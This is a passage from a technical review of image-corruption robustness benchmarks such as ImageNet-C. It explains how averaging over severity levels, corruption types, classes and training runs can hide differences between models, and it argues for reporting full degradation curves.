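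That assumption fails badly on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on clean images comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted only to the weaker models would predict almost no progress for the stronger ones, so all of them would appear to have high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues instead fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. Corruption benchmarks don't select images this way, so a bend this sharp is unlikely there, but a model at 90% clean accuracy would still be more accurate than the standard models that define the trend.

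## What averaging over severity levels hides

mCE, relative mCE, the retention ratio and effective robustness all start from a model's average results over the severity levels of each corruption. A model that handles mild corruption well and strong corruption badly can therefore get the same score as one that is mediocre throughout.

A degradation curve plots a model's error against the strength of one corruption. On ImageNet-C, the severity average is the mean height of that curve at five points, all with the same weight:

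$$\bar{E}^{f}_{c}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich aggregate over severity levels because a corruption such as Gaussian noise can be "benign or destructive" depending on its severity. That is a good reason to test several levels, but it doesn't determine how much weight each level should get.

### Two models with the same average

This example uses two invented models, one whose error rises steeply with corruption severity and one whose error barely rises. All values are error rates in per cent.

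| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steep model | 20 | 25 | 35 | 60 | 85 | 45 |
| Flat model | 41 | 43 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 45 |
| Steep minus flat | −21 | −18 | −10 | +13 | +36 | 0 |

Both models average 45% error, so their corruption errors (CEs) are identical. But their error curves cross between levels 3 and 4. The steep model makes about half as many errors as the flat one at level 1 and nearly twice as many at level 5.

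Measures that use clean error do separate the two models. Suppose the steep model has a clean error of 18% and the flat one 40%. Under corruption, the steep model then loses 27 points of accuracy and keeps 67% of its clean accuracy, while the flat one loses 5 points and keeps 92%. The flat model scores better on both measures, even though it is less accurate on clean images and at the first three severity levels.

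Changing which levels are averaged breaks the tie. Some researchers test only at level 5, where the flat model wins by 36 points. Others leave out level 5, and the steep model then wins by 9 points (35% against 44%).

### Weighting levels by how often they occur

The frequency weights in Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness can also apply to severity levels. If level $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the corrupted images in a deployment, the expected error on those images is $\sum_s p_s E_s$. The table gives this error for three sets of frequencies.

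| Frequencies of levels 1 to 5 | Steep model (%) | Flat model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03 | 28.3 | 42.8 |
| 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50 | 65.1 | 47.2 |

The steep model is much better than the flat one if most corruption is mild, and much worse if most of it is strong. If only levels 1 and 5 occurred, the steep model would have the lower expected error as long as level 5 made up less than 37% of the images.

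An operator can choose between these two models without exact frequencies, knowing only that stronger levels are never more common than milder ones. Under any such frequencies, a model's expected error is a weighted average of its mean errors over level 1 alone, levels 1 to 2, levels 1 to 3 and so on, so comparing these running averages is enough. They are 20, 22.5, 26.7, 35 and 45 for the steep model and 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45 for the flat one. The steep model's running average is never higher than the flat model's, so its expected error can't be higher either.

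The frequency of each severity level is hard to estimate more precisely because images from a real camera don't come with severity labels. A naturally foggy photograph has no clean original, so we can't assign it a level by measuring how much it differs from one. An estimate for a whole deployment also needs the share of uncorrupted images, which the five-level average leaves out.

### Levels where every model succeeds or fails

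At some levels a corruption is so mild that every model does about as well as on clean images, and at others it is so strong that every model fails. These are floor and ceiling effects, here in terms of error. Such levels reveal little about the differences between models, but they still enter the average. Two more invented models show the effect:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Mean of levels 2–4 |
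| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P error (%) | 25 | 30 | 45 | 80 | 98 | 55.6 | 51.7 |
| Model Q error (%) | 25 | 35 | 60 | 90 | 98 | 61.6 | 61.7 |

P leads Q by an average of 10 points at levels 2 to 4, where the models differ, but by only 6 points across all five levels. P makes 16% fewer errors than Q at the middle levels and 10% fewer overall. Exact ties at levels 1 and 5 can't change which model ranks first, but they shrink the average gap.

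AlexNet's average error of 92.3% on impulse noise is close to the maximum of 100%. If its error at severity level 1 were as low as 70%, its error at the other four levels would average about 98%.

Saxena and colleagues found a strong floor effect in vision-language models. They tested nine models on 42 corruptions, giving 378 results at each severity level. On MMBench, accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point in 304 results at low severity, 182 at mid severity and 94 at high severity. The effect was more persistent on MMMU-Pro, where accuracy fell by no more than one point in about half (188) of the high-severity results.

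Because many drops are close to zero, the highest severity level largely determines the average drop. On MMBench, low-severity corruption removes an average of 1.6% of the accuracy gained from seeing the image, mid-severity corruption removes 4.0% and high-severity corruption removes 9.7%. The three levels have equal weight in the average, but high severity accounts for 63% of the sum (calculated from rounded values).

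Removing levels where scores are at the floor or ceiling would make differences between models clearer, but which levels are useful depends on the models. A level at which every current network fails may separate later ones, and a model that does poorly at level 1 has a problem users would want to know about. Hendrycks and Dietterich deliberately chose a range from "negligible to pulverizing", which has helped keep the benchmark usable for models much stronger than AlexNet. If each paper picked its own informative levels, scores from different papers would no longer be comparable.

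### The spacing between levels

Severity levels are only ordinal, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. ImageNet-C's standard deviations for Gaussian noise (0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38) grow by 0.04 at the first step and by 0.12 at the last. The steps are nearly equal as ratios, however, with each standard deviation about 1.5 times the previous one.

The choice of scale can decide a close comparison. Suppose we draw the steep and flat models' error curves by joining their points at these five noise levels with straight lines. If the horizontal axis is the standard deviation of the noise, the steep model's mean error is 50.7% and the flat model's is 45.9%, so the flat model wins. If the axis is the logarithm of the standard deviation, the means are 42.5% and 44.9%, and the steep model wins. Weighting the five levels equally avoids the choice of a physical scale,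 but only because the benchmark's designers have already chosen the levels.

Benchmarks with similar labels can also differ greatly in strength. Saxena and colleagues set their severities independently of ImageNet-C. Their high-severity Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.10) and JPEG compression (quality 20) both fall between ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2, while their strongest contrast reduction is about equal to level 4. Their high-severity JPEG compression lowers the MMBench accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models by only 0.31 points on average. This doesn't show that the models can handle heavy compression, because ImageNet-C compresses images much more, down to quality 7.

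### Measuring the strength of each level

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far each severity level moves an image from its clean original. Their taxonomy groups degradations by where they arise, such as in the lens or during transmission, and by how they look. For the measurements, they applied 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions to COCO photographs and compared the results with the originals in three ways:

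- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the squared difference between pixels in decibels (dB), with higher values for closer images.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and equals 0 for identical images.

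The table shows PSNR and LPIPS for five of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise | LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| JPEG compression | PSNR (dB) | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| JPEG compression | LPIPS | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
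| Frosted glass blur | PSNR (dB) | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Frosted glass blur | LPIPS | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.491 |
| Saturate | PSNR (dB) | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Saturate | LPIPS | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Elastic transformation | PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Elastic transformation | LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

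Each step in severity lowers PSNR by 2.5 to 3.3 dB for Gaussian noise but by only about 0.5 to 1.2 dB for JPEG compression. By PSNR, the strongest JPEG compression leaves an image closer to the original than the weakest Gaussian noise does. At level 3, PSNR ranges from 9.7 dB for frost to 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, and this 17 dB gap is a roughly fiftyfold difference in squared pixel error.

Some corruptions don't get steadily stronger as the severity level rises. For saturate, which changes the intensity of colours, LPIPS is lowest at level 3. PSNR is almost the same at levels 3 and 5 for glass blur and is also irregular for frost, although LPIPS rises at every level for both.

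For elastic transformation, level 2 distorts images the most by both measures in the table and by SSIM. This fits the drop in the AugMix-trained network's error from level 2 to level 3. But that network made the most errors at level 5, which distorts images less than level 2 by all three measures, so distance from the original does not measure how hard the images are to classify.

At level 3, brightness changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does, with a PSNR of 12.9 dB against 15.8 dB, but AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on any other corruption. Adjusting the severity levels to give every corruption the same PSNR at level 3 would make brightness weaker, although it is already the easiest type.

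The three measures also rank the corruptions differently by strength. By SSIM, the mildest fog changes images more than the strongest Gaussian noise does, but the LPIPS distance for that noise is more than three times the distance for the fog. An SSIM of 0.933 is surprisingly high for such strong noise, so the SSIM values may depend on how the software computed them. Becker and colleagues call their measurements descriptive rather than predictive of task difficulty, and they keep the original severity levels instead of proposing a new scale. Keeping them seems right, since any common scale would have to favour one measure over the others.

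At the same nominal level, ImageNet-C's corruptions generally reduced the performance of the object detector YOLOv10-m more than distortions from image-quality research, whose designers spaced the levels by visible change. Two versions of Gaussian blur therefore aren't interchangeable just because both have levels 1 to 5. Elastic transformation moves the objects in an image but not the boxes that mark their correct locations, so part of a detector's measured loss may come from outdated boxes.

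### Does more severity mean more harm?

Saxena and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy drop grows with severity. They recorded a violation whenever the drop shrank from low to mid severity or from mid to high. They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between severity and the drop. The correlation is 1 if the drop grows at both steps and −1 if it shrinks at both.

| Test | Share of curves with a violation (%) | Mean rank correlation |
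| --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench | 30.2 | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1 | 0.34 |

With only three levels, both statistics are coarse. If severity had no effect and the three drops fell in random order, 83% of the curves would contain a violation and the mean correlation would be 0. Severity therefore clearly matters on MMBench and has a weaker effect on MMMU-Pro. The exact rates are a little uncertain because the paper defines violations inconsistently. The main text excludes ties, but the caption of the results table counts any curve whose drop does not strictly increase.

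Many of the violations, especially on MMMU-Pro, may be noise. Saxena and colleagues argue that they reflect "true model behavior", because the models answer deterministically and each image gets a fixed version of the corruption. This setup rules out differences between repeated runs, but a different sample of questions could still give a different order.

The counts of changed answers give a rough idea of the uncertainty. On MMMU-Pro, low-severity corruption changes 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right, for a net drop of 0.42 points. With 532 questions, the standard error of this drop, calculated here from the average rates, is about 0.9 points if the questions are independent. The average drop is 0.89 points at mid severity and 1.65 at high severity. Differences this small could easily change sign by chance, so a violation rate of 56% is weak evidence that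 stronger corruption often helps.

The evidence for glass blur is much better. On MMBench, the accuracy drop shrinks as severity rises in three of the four model families (values in percentage points):

| Models | Low | Mid | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL, average of three | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| InternVL3.5, average of three | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Gemma 3, one model | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

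The fourth family, Molmo2, also loses slightly more accuracy at low severity than at high. Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur is harmful because these models process an image in small patches, and the blur disturbs the structure inside each patch. That could explain why the drop is large, but not why it is smaller at high severity.

The blur settings may explain this. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and also smooths the image, but the paper lists only the amount of smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the shuffling stays the same, stronger smoothing may hide some of the damage from it. The severity labels would then rank images by how blurry they look rather than by how much their pixels are displaced.

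A severity average hides all of this, because swapping the errors between levels doesn't change it. When the curve is non-monotonic, a deployment with mostly mild corruption can also have a larger expected loss than the plain average. For example, if 60% of glass-blurred images were at low severity, 30% at mid and 10% at high, the expected loss for the InternVL3.5 models works out to 9.1 points, compared with a plain average of 8.4.

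### Steady but unequal increases in crowd counting

Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, found a more regular pattern in models that estimate how many people are in a picture. They tested 26 models on four datasets with 23 corruptions at light, moderate and high severity. Their main measure of damage is the rise in a model's average counting error, as a percentage of its error on clean images. Averaged over the models and datasets, the damage grows at every step up in severity for all 23 corruptions.

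This is consistent with the violations in vision-language models, because Hasan and Peng averaged over many models before checking the order, which removes much of the random variation, while Saxena and colleagues checked each model separately. Hasan and Peng note that individual models or images may not follow the same pattern. When Saxena and colleagues combine all corruptions, their average results also rise from level to level. Glass blur is unusual because its reversal remains after averaging over models.

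In crowd counting, far-field defocus, which blurs the distant part of a crowd, raises the counting error by 17.71% at light severity and 181.89% at high severity. The average increase over the three severity levels is 98.75%, which implies about 97% at moderate severity if the per-level and overall figures use the same averaging. The average is therefore close to the estimated increase at moderate severity, but more than five times the increase at light severity. Cast shadows, the least harmful corruption, raise the error by an average of 11.50%.

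Hasan and Peng set the blur to 5, 10 and 15% of the typical distance between neighbouring heads, so it grows in equal steps. The counting error grows unevenly, by about 18 percentage points from clean images to light severity, then by about 79 and 85 points at the next two steps (calculated here). The number of depth layers also increases from two to four, so the comparison doesn't isolate blur strength. Still, it shows that spacing a physical setting evenly doesn't produce evenly spaced difficulty.

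Unlike a classifier's error rate, counting error also has no upper limit, so a very destructive level can dominate the severity average even more. For far-field defocus, high severity accounts for about 61% of the sum, and doubling the damage at that level would raise the average from 99% to about 159%.

Hasan and Peng took more care than most to make their severity levels realistic. For rain and snow, they compared the synthetic images with real weather photographs and kept selected statistics, such as contrast and colour saturation, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This makes the levels more plausible, but it doesn't establish how often each one would occur in practice. They also say explicitly that equal labels don't imply equal difficulty across corruptions, so light rain may not be as hard as light snow.

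### When the severity average is enough

If one model has lower error than another at every severity level, the plain average ranks the two correctly, regardless of how often each level occurs in deployment or how the levels are spaced. Reporting all five errors instead of their average would change only the size of the gap between the models.

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B are both 88.4% accurate on clean MMBench images. When Saxena and colleagues enlarged the images by interpolation, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 2.6, 13.1 and 26.3 points at the three severities, while Molmo2-8B lost 3.5, 18.9 and 33.9. The average losses are 14.0 and 18.8 points, and no weighting of the levels could reverse the order because Molmo2-8B lost more at every severity.

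The average also has practical advantages. It is easy to compare across papers, and a 10-point fluke at one of five levels moves it by only 2 points. It is probably more stable than a result from a single level, though less stable than an average of five independent tests, because ImageNet-C uses the same photographs at every level. It also prevents researchers from reporting only the level at which their method does best.

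Averaging over severity levels hides whether two models' error curves cross. ResNet-50 has a lower average error than AlexNet on all 15 corruption types, but it could still have higher error at some of the 75 combinations of type and level. A crossing is less likely when the averages are far apart, so the individual levels matter much more for models with nearly equal averages.

On glass blur, Qwen3-VL-4B loses more than Molmo2-8B at low severity (7.0 points versus 6.3) but less at mid severity (5.4 versus 6.7). The test has 869 questions, so these gaps amount to about six and 11 questions, and this reversal could be chance.

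## What averaging over corruption types and test conditions hides

After averaging over severity levels, mCE averages over the 15 corruption types, so the score depends on which types the benchmark's designers chose. ImageNet-C has three kinds of pixel noise and four kinds of blur. A training method that lowers corruption error (CE) by 15 points on all seven lowers mCE by 7 points, while the same improvement on brightness alone lowers it by 1 point.

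### Gains on noise, losses elsewhere

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to make ResNet-50 more robust by denoising every input image with non-local means, a filter that averages pixels with similar surroundings. They set the filter's strength from an estimate of the noise in each image, so it should have left noise-free images almost untouched. But mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute the increase to the filter removing fine detail even from images without noise, a slight blurring that cancelled the gains on noisy ones.

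A 5.4-point rise in mCE means that CE rose by a total of 81 points across the 15 corruption types. If denoising had lowered CE by 10 points on each of the three noise types, CE on the other 12 would have had to rise by about 9 points on average. Testing the filter only on noise would then have shown an improvement, so averaging over many types led to the right conclusion in this case.

The average can also hide a real difference between networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two designs that process an image at several scales at once, Multigrid networks and MSDNets. Both have a clean error of 24.6%, and their mCEs are almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.6. But the Multigrid network is noticeably better on noise, so it must lose most of that advantage on other corruption types. The difference matters for a camera that works in low light, where images tend to be noisy.

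### Measuring overlap between corruptions

Two corruptions overlap if models that resist one also tend to resist the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by training three copies of a network. Copy $m_1$ trains on a mixture of clean images and images with corruption $c_1$, copy $m_2$ does the same with $c_2$, and a standard copy trains only on clean images. With $R^{m}_{c}$ for the retention ratio of model $m$ on corruption $c$, the overlapping score is

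$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the test corruption itself. Suppose training on blur raises retention on blurred images from 0.6 to 0.8, and training on noise raises it to 0.7. The fraction for blurred images is then 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If training on blur gives a quarter of the benefit that training on noise gives on noisy images, the overlapping score is (0.5 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.38. The score is less reliable for mild corruptions such as brightness, because even direct training improves retention only slightly, which makes the denominator small.

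Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures, which gave similar results. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlap considerably. They then split the benchmark into the eight types that contribute most to the total overlap (noise, blur and pixelation) and the other seven. The table gives mean CEs for five ResNet-50s on each group. "Stylized images" are training images repainted in the style of paintings, and ANT (adversarial noise training) trains a network on noise chosen to confuse it.

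| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation (8 types) | Other 7 types | Border | Obstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| With stylized images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods help more on the first group. Its eight corruption types account for about 83% of ANT's improvement in mCE (calculated from rounded values). ANT has a lower mCE than AugMix, but AugMix is better on the other seven types and would rank ahead overall if the first group had less than a third of the weight instead of 53%.

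Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to the imbalance in ImageNet-C, which researchers used to judge their methods. This is plausible, but the table can't establish it. ANT trains on noise, so it would probably help most with noise whatever the benchmark contained.

The last two columns show corruptions that don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. "Border" adds a frame 10 to 45 pixels thick in a single random shade, and "obstruction" covers a random square 50 to 120 pixels wide. On both, three of the four robust networks do worse than the ordinary one, and DeepAugment, which has the best mCE, does worst. If the benchmark included these two corruptions, the four methods would keep their order, but DeepAugment's lead over AugMix would shrink from about 4.7 points to 3.0 (also a calculation).

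### Choosing a more balanced list

As one remedy, Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. Their later results point towards a looser rule. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to their overlapping scores. Five of the categories are spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 ImageNet models, the accuracy drops on two corruptions had a mean correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 if they didn't.

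They then drew thousands of random benchmarks from these categories and checked how well the models' average drop on each one predicted their drop on natural test sets. The table shows mean correlations for two of those sets.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, from two categories | 0.691 | 0.695 |
| 6, from three categories | 0.733 | 0.732 |
| 6, one from each category | 0.751 | 0.757 |
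| 12, two from each category | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| 18, three from each category | 0.785 | 0.796 |

Covering more categories helps at a fixed size. Adding second and third members of each category also helps, even though they overlap with the first, so balance between categories seems to matter more than avoiding all overlap. The correlations are much higher than the 0.25 and 0.06 that Taori and colleagues found for effective robustness on the same two test sets, perhaps partly because absolute drops still reflect differences in clean accuracy.

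### The mean or the worst corruption

Reporting a model's worst corruption type avoids the problem of duplicates. Adding a fourth kind of noise to a benchmark changes every model's mean, but it hardly changes the maximum if the new type resembles the old ones. The two summaries can also disagree about which model is better. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives accuracies for three versions of a Wide ResNet on 15 types of corruption from CIFAR-10-C:

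| Training | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on worst type (%) | Worst type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 51.1 | Frosted glass blur |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 68.8 | Impulse noise |
| Gaussian noise | 81.2 | 58.9 | Contrast |

The noise-trained network's mean accuracy is 0.3 points higher than the adversarially trained network's, but its accuracy on the worst corruption type is almost 10 points lower. Noise training also introduced this weakness, since the ordinary network classifies 92.2% of the low-contrast images correctly.

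The maximum error over corruption types depends heavily on how strong the designers made each corruption. All seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main comparison have their highest error on impulse noise (calculated from rounded CEs), so a worst-type score for them would be an impulse-noise score. Ranked by CE, the worst type is glass blur for ResNet-50, JPEG compression for SqueezeNet and pixelation for VGG-11. VGG-11's CE of 107 on pixelation means it does worse than AlexNet on that corruption, although its overall mCE of 93.5 is better than AlexNet's.

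Outside vision, Windmann and colleagues test models that forecast sensor readings, such as air quality or road traffic, after adding eight kinds of sensor fault to the input. They average over severity within each fault but take the maximum over faults, so that a low mean can't hide a severe failure on one of them. They also report means, which provides evidence on how the choice between mean and maximum affects the verdict on a method.

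The worst-fault error and the average error over all faults lead to different conclusions about RevIN, a method that rescales each input window by that window's own statistics. RevIN raised the worst-fault error on all four datasets but lowered the average error on two of them, because it made the forecasts on clean data more accurate. The ratio of faulty to clean error didn't improve, either for the worst fault or on average. On those two datasets, RevIN might still suit a user who expects the faults to occur about equally often, but not one who needs to limit the error under the worst fault.

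Reports can also supplement the mean with the spread across test conditions. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021) reports the minimum, maximum and mean accuracy over 69 test sets, along with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Most of its test sets combine two degradations, such as noise and rotation, whereas ImageNet-C applies one at a time. A low coefficient can accompany low accuracy. Training ResNet-50 on corrupted images tended to make its accuracy more even across the test sets, but it also lowered the minimum, mean and maximum. Each test set has only 500 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the lowest of the 69 results is low partly by chance.

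### Errors concentrated in a few classes

Every score so far also averages over object classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured accuracy separately for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which have equal numbers of images. An ordinary ResNet-56 was 92.9% accurate on clean images overall but only 83.7% on cats, its weakest class, which it tends to confuse with dogs.

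Under most of the corruptions that Benz and colleagues tested, the class with the lowest accuracy changed from cats to dogs. Under frost and pixelation, accuracy was much lower on dogs than on any other class. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was far higher on the seventh class (frogs, in CIFAR-10's usual order) than on the rest, because the network labelled many noisy images of other things as frogs. High accuracy on one class can therefore result from the network misclassifying images of other classes.

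Methods that raise the average can widen these gaps. Adversarial training improved the mean on CIFAR-10-C in the comparison above. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-56 was 78.9% accurate on clean images, but its weakest class was about 30 points below that average. With ordinary training, the weakest class was only about 9 points below the average. Giving weak classes more weight during adversarial training cut the 30-point gap to about 10 points but lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points.

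Class-level results on ImageNet-C would be much noisier. The benchmark has 50 photographs per class, so a class accuracy near 50% at one severity of one corruption has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Pooling all 75 combinations of corruption and severity would reduce this error less than pooling 75 independent samples would, because every combination uses the same 50 photographs.

### Image files

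The JPEG compression in the released ImageNet-C files, which lowered a noise-trained InceptionV3's accuracy on the strongest Gaussian noise by 47 points, also affects comparisons between networks. The table, from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, shows the percentage accuracy of that network and an ordinary InceptionV3, averaged over the five severity levels. The released-file figures for fog and contrast were averaged from the paper's results at each level.

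| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, released files | Noise-trained, released files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

When the corruptions are applied in memory, noise training raises accuracy by 27 points on Gaussian noise and lowers it by about 6 on fog and contrast. With the released files, the gain shrinks to less than 4 points and the losses disappear. On these files, the noise-trained network is more accurate than the ordinary one at the three mildest levels of fog and contrast. It is also more accurate on the JPEG corruption itself (63.6% against 56.2%, in memory), which may be why compression lowers its accuracy less on foggy images.

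Neither version is wrong. The released files resemble the output of a camera that stores JPEGs, but not the images in a system that reads directly from the sensor. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its images come as uncompressed arrays.

### Networks that adapt to the test images

ImageNet-C's standard protocol treats each test image in isolation. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue that this is too strict for many uses, since a car's camera in a sandstorm records thousands of similarly degraded images in a row. They use the corrupted images, without labels, to update the networks' batch normalization statistics.

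A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation. Both normally come from the training images, and corruption makes them inaccurate. Schneider and colleagues blend the training mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ test images, and treat the variances in the same way:

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The constant $N$ sets how many test images the training statistics count as. With $N=16$ and eight test images, the test statistics get a third of the weight. The network's learned weights don't change.

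| Network | mCE, no adaptation | mCE, 8 images | mCE, full adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), ImageNet only | 66.6 | n/a | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), Instagram and ImageNet | 51.7 | n/a | 51.6 |

Full adaptation lowers the mCE of the ordinary ResNet-50 to 62.2, the same as the published mCE of the much larger ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) without adaptation. Adaptation also reverses the ranking of ANT and AugMix, even with only eight images. The lead that Instagram pretraining gives ResNeXt-101 falls from 14.9 points to 5.1 with full adaptation.

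These gains depend on a favourable setup in which all the images in a batch have the same corruption at the same severity. That is realistic for a dirty lens or a badly calibrated scanner, but not for a website that receives unrelated photographs from thousands of phones, where a batch would mix many corruptions. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting adapted scores next to the usual ones, which seems right, since a score of 62.2 measures a different ability with adaptation than without it.

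### Training data that resemble the test

Readers can't tell from an mCE whether the network was trained on any of the test corruptions. For example, the training images for the noise-trained InceptionV3 had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, which covers all five ImageNet-C levels. Training on this one corruption improved three of the 15 scores, because it also helped with shot noise and impulse noise, which weren't in the training images. In the in-memory test, the network's accuracy was 67.5% on shot noise and 66.4% on impulse noise, compared with 38.7% and 38.0% for the ordinary network.

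Overlap between training images and test corruptions is harder to detect in networks pretrained on images from the web. Many of these images have been JPEG-compressed, and some are blurred, dark or foggy, so the training data probably included degradations similar to many ImageNet-C corruptions. Adapting the normalization did not help the smaller Instagram network and made the largest one slightly worse, raising its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Similar degradations in the training images could explain this result, but so could more robust features learned from a larger and more varied training set.

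The distinction may not matter to someone choosing a network to use, because a network trained on foggy images will still be useful in fog. It does matter for claims about generalization, because a low mCE from a web-trained network is only weak evidence that the network would handle a corruption that doesn't appear in images on the web.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same code and data can produce different scores because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the images. These differences may not show up in clean accuracy. Windmann and colleagues repeated their training and tuning with three seeds, and the worst-fault ratio varied by no more than 0.118 for 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The clearest exception was the PatchTST model on air-quality data. Its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst fault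 multiplied that error by about 1.4 with two seeds and by 3.5 with the third. The seeds also affected which settings the tuning selected, so randomness in training isn't the only cause, and these forecasting results may not carry over to image classifiers.

For mCE, overlap between corruption types makes this variation larger. Suppose each of a network's 15 CEs varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the CEs vary independently, their changes largely cancel, and mCE has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the CEs within each of ImageNet-C's four groups rise and fall together, but the groups vary independently, the standard deviation is about 1.0. The difference between two networks' scores varies more than either score, so a gap would have to reach about 2.8 points in the grouped case, compared with 1.5 in the independent case, to exceed two standard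 deviations.

The 2 points are invented, but the two published mCEs for an ordinary ResNet-50 differ by 1.4 points, which suggests a similar scale. Differences in training code may account for part of that gap. A difference of less than about 1.5 points between two single runs is therefore not good evidence that one method is better. Somewhat larger differences are also doubtful unless each network was trained several times and the spread is reported.

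## Reporting full degradation curves

Researchers can avoid most of the averaging in summary metrics by publishing a model's degradation curve for each corruption. The curves show whether two models' curves cross, at what severity each model starts to fail, and which corruptions raise its error most. ImageNet-C's five severity levels, plus clean error at severity zero, already give six points per curve.

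### Early curves

Researchers were reporting full degradation curves before mCE was introduced. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with five distortions, each at 9 to 11 strengths, partly to find the level at which performance starts to fall. Even moderate blur lowered accuracy considerably, but they judged that JPEG compression mattered only below a quality setting of 10. Under noise, the deeper networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the other two.

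The JPEG result shows why papers should report the numbers behind their curves. In ImageNet-C, AlexNet loses an average of 17.2 points to JPEG compression over five quality settings, only one of which is below 10. Even if AlexNet lost all its accuracy at that setting, it would still lose about 7 points on average at the other four. Dodge and Karam also tested a version of AlexNet. The two studies prepared their images differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but it is also hard to judge by eye where a curve starts to fall.

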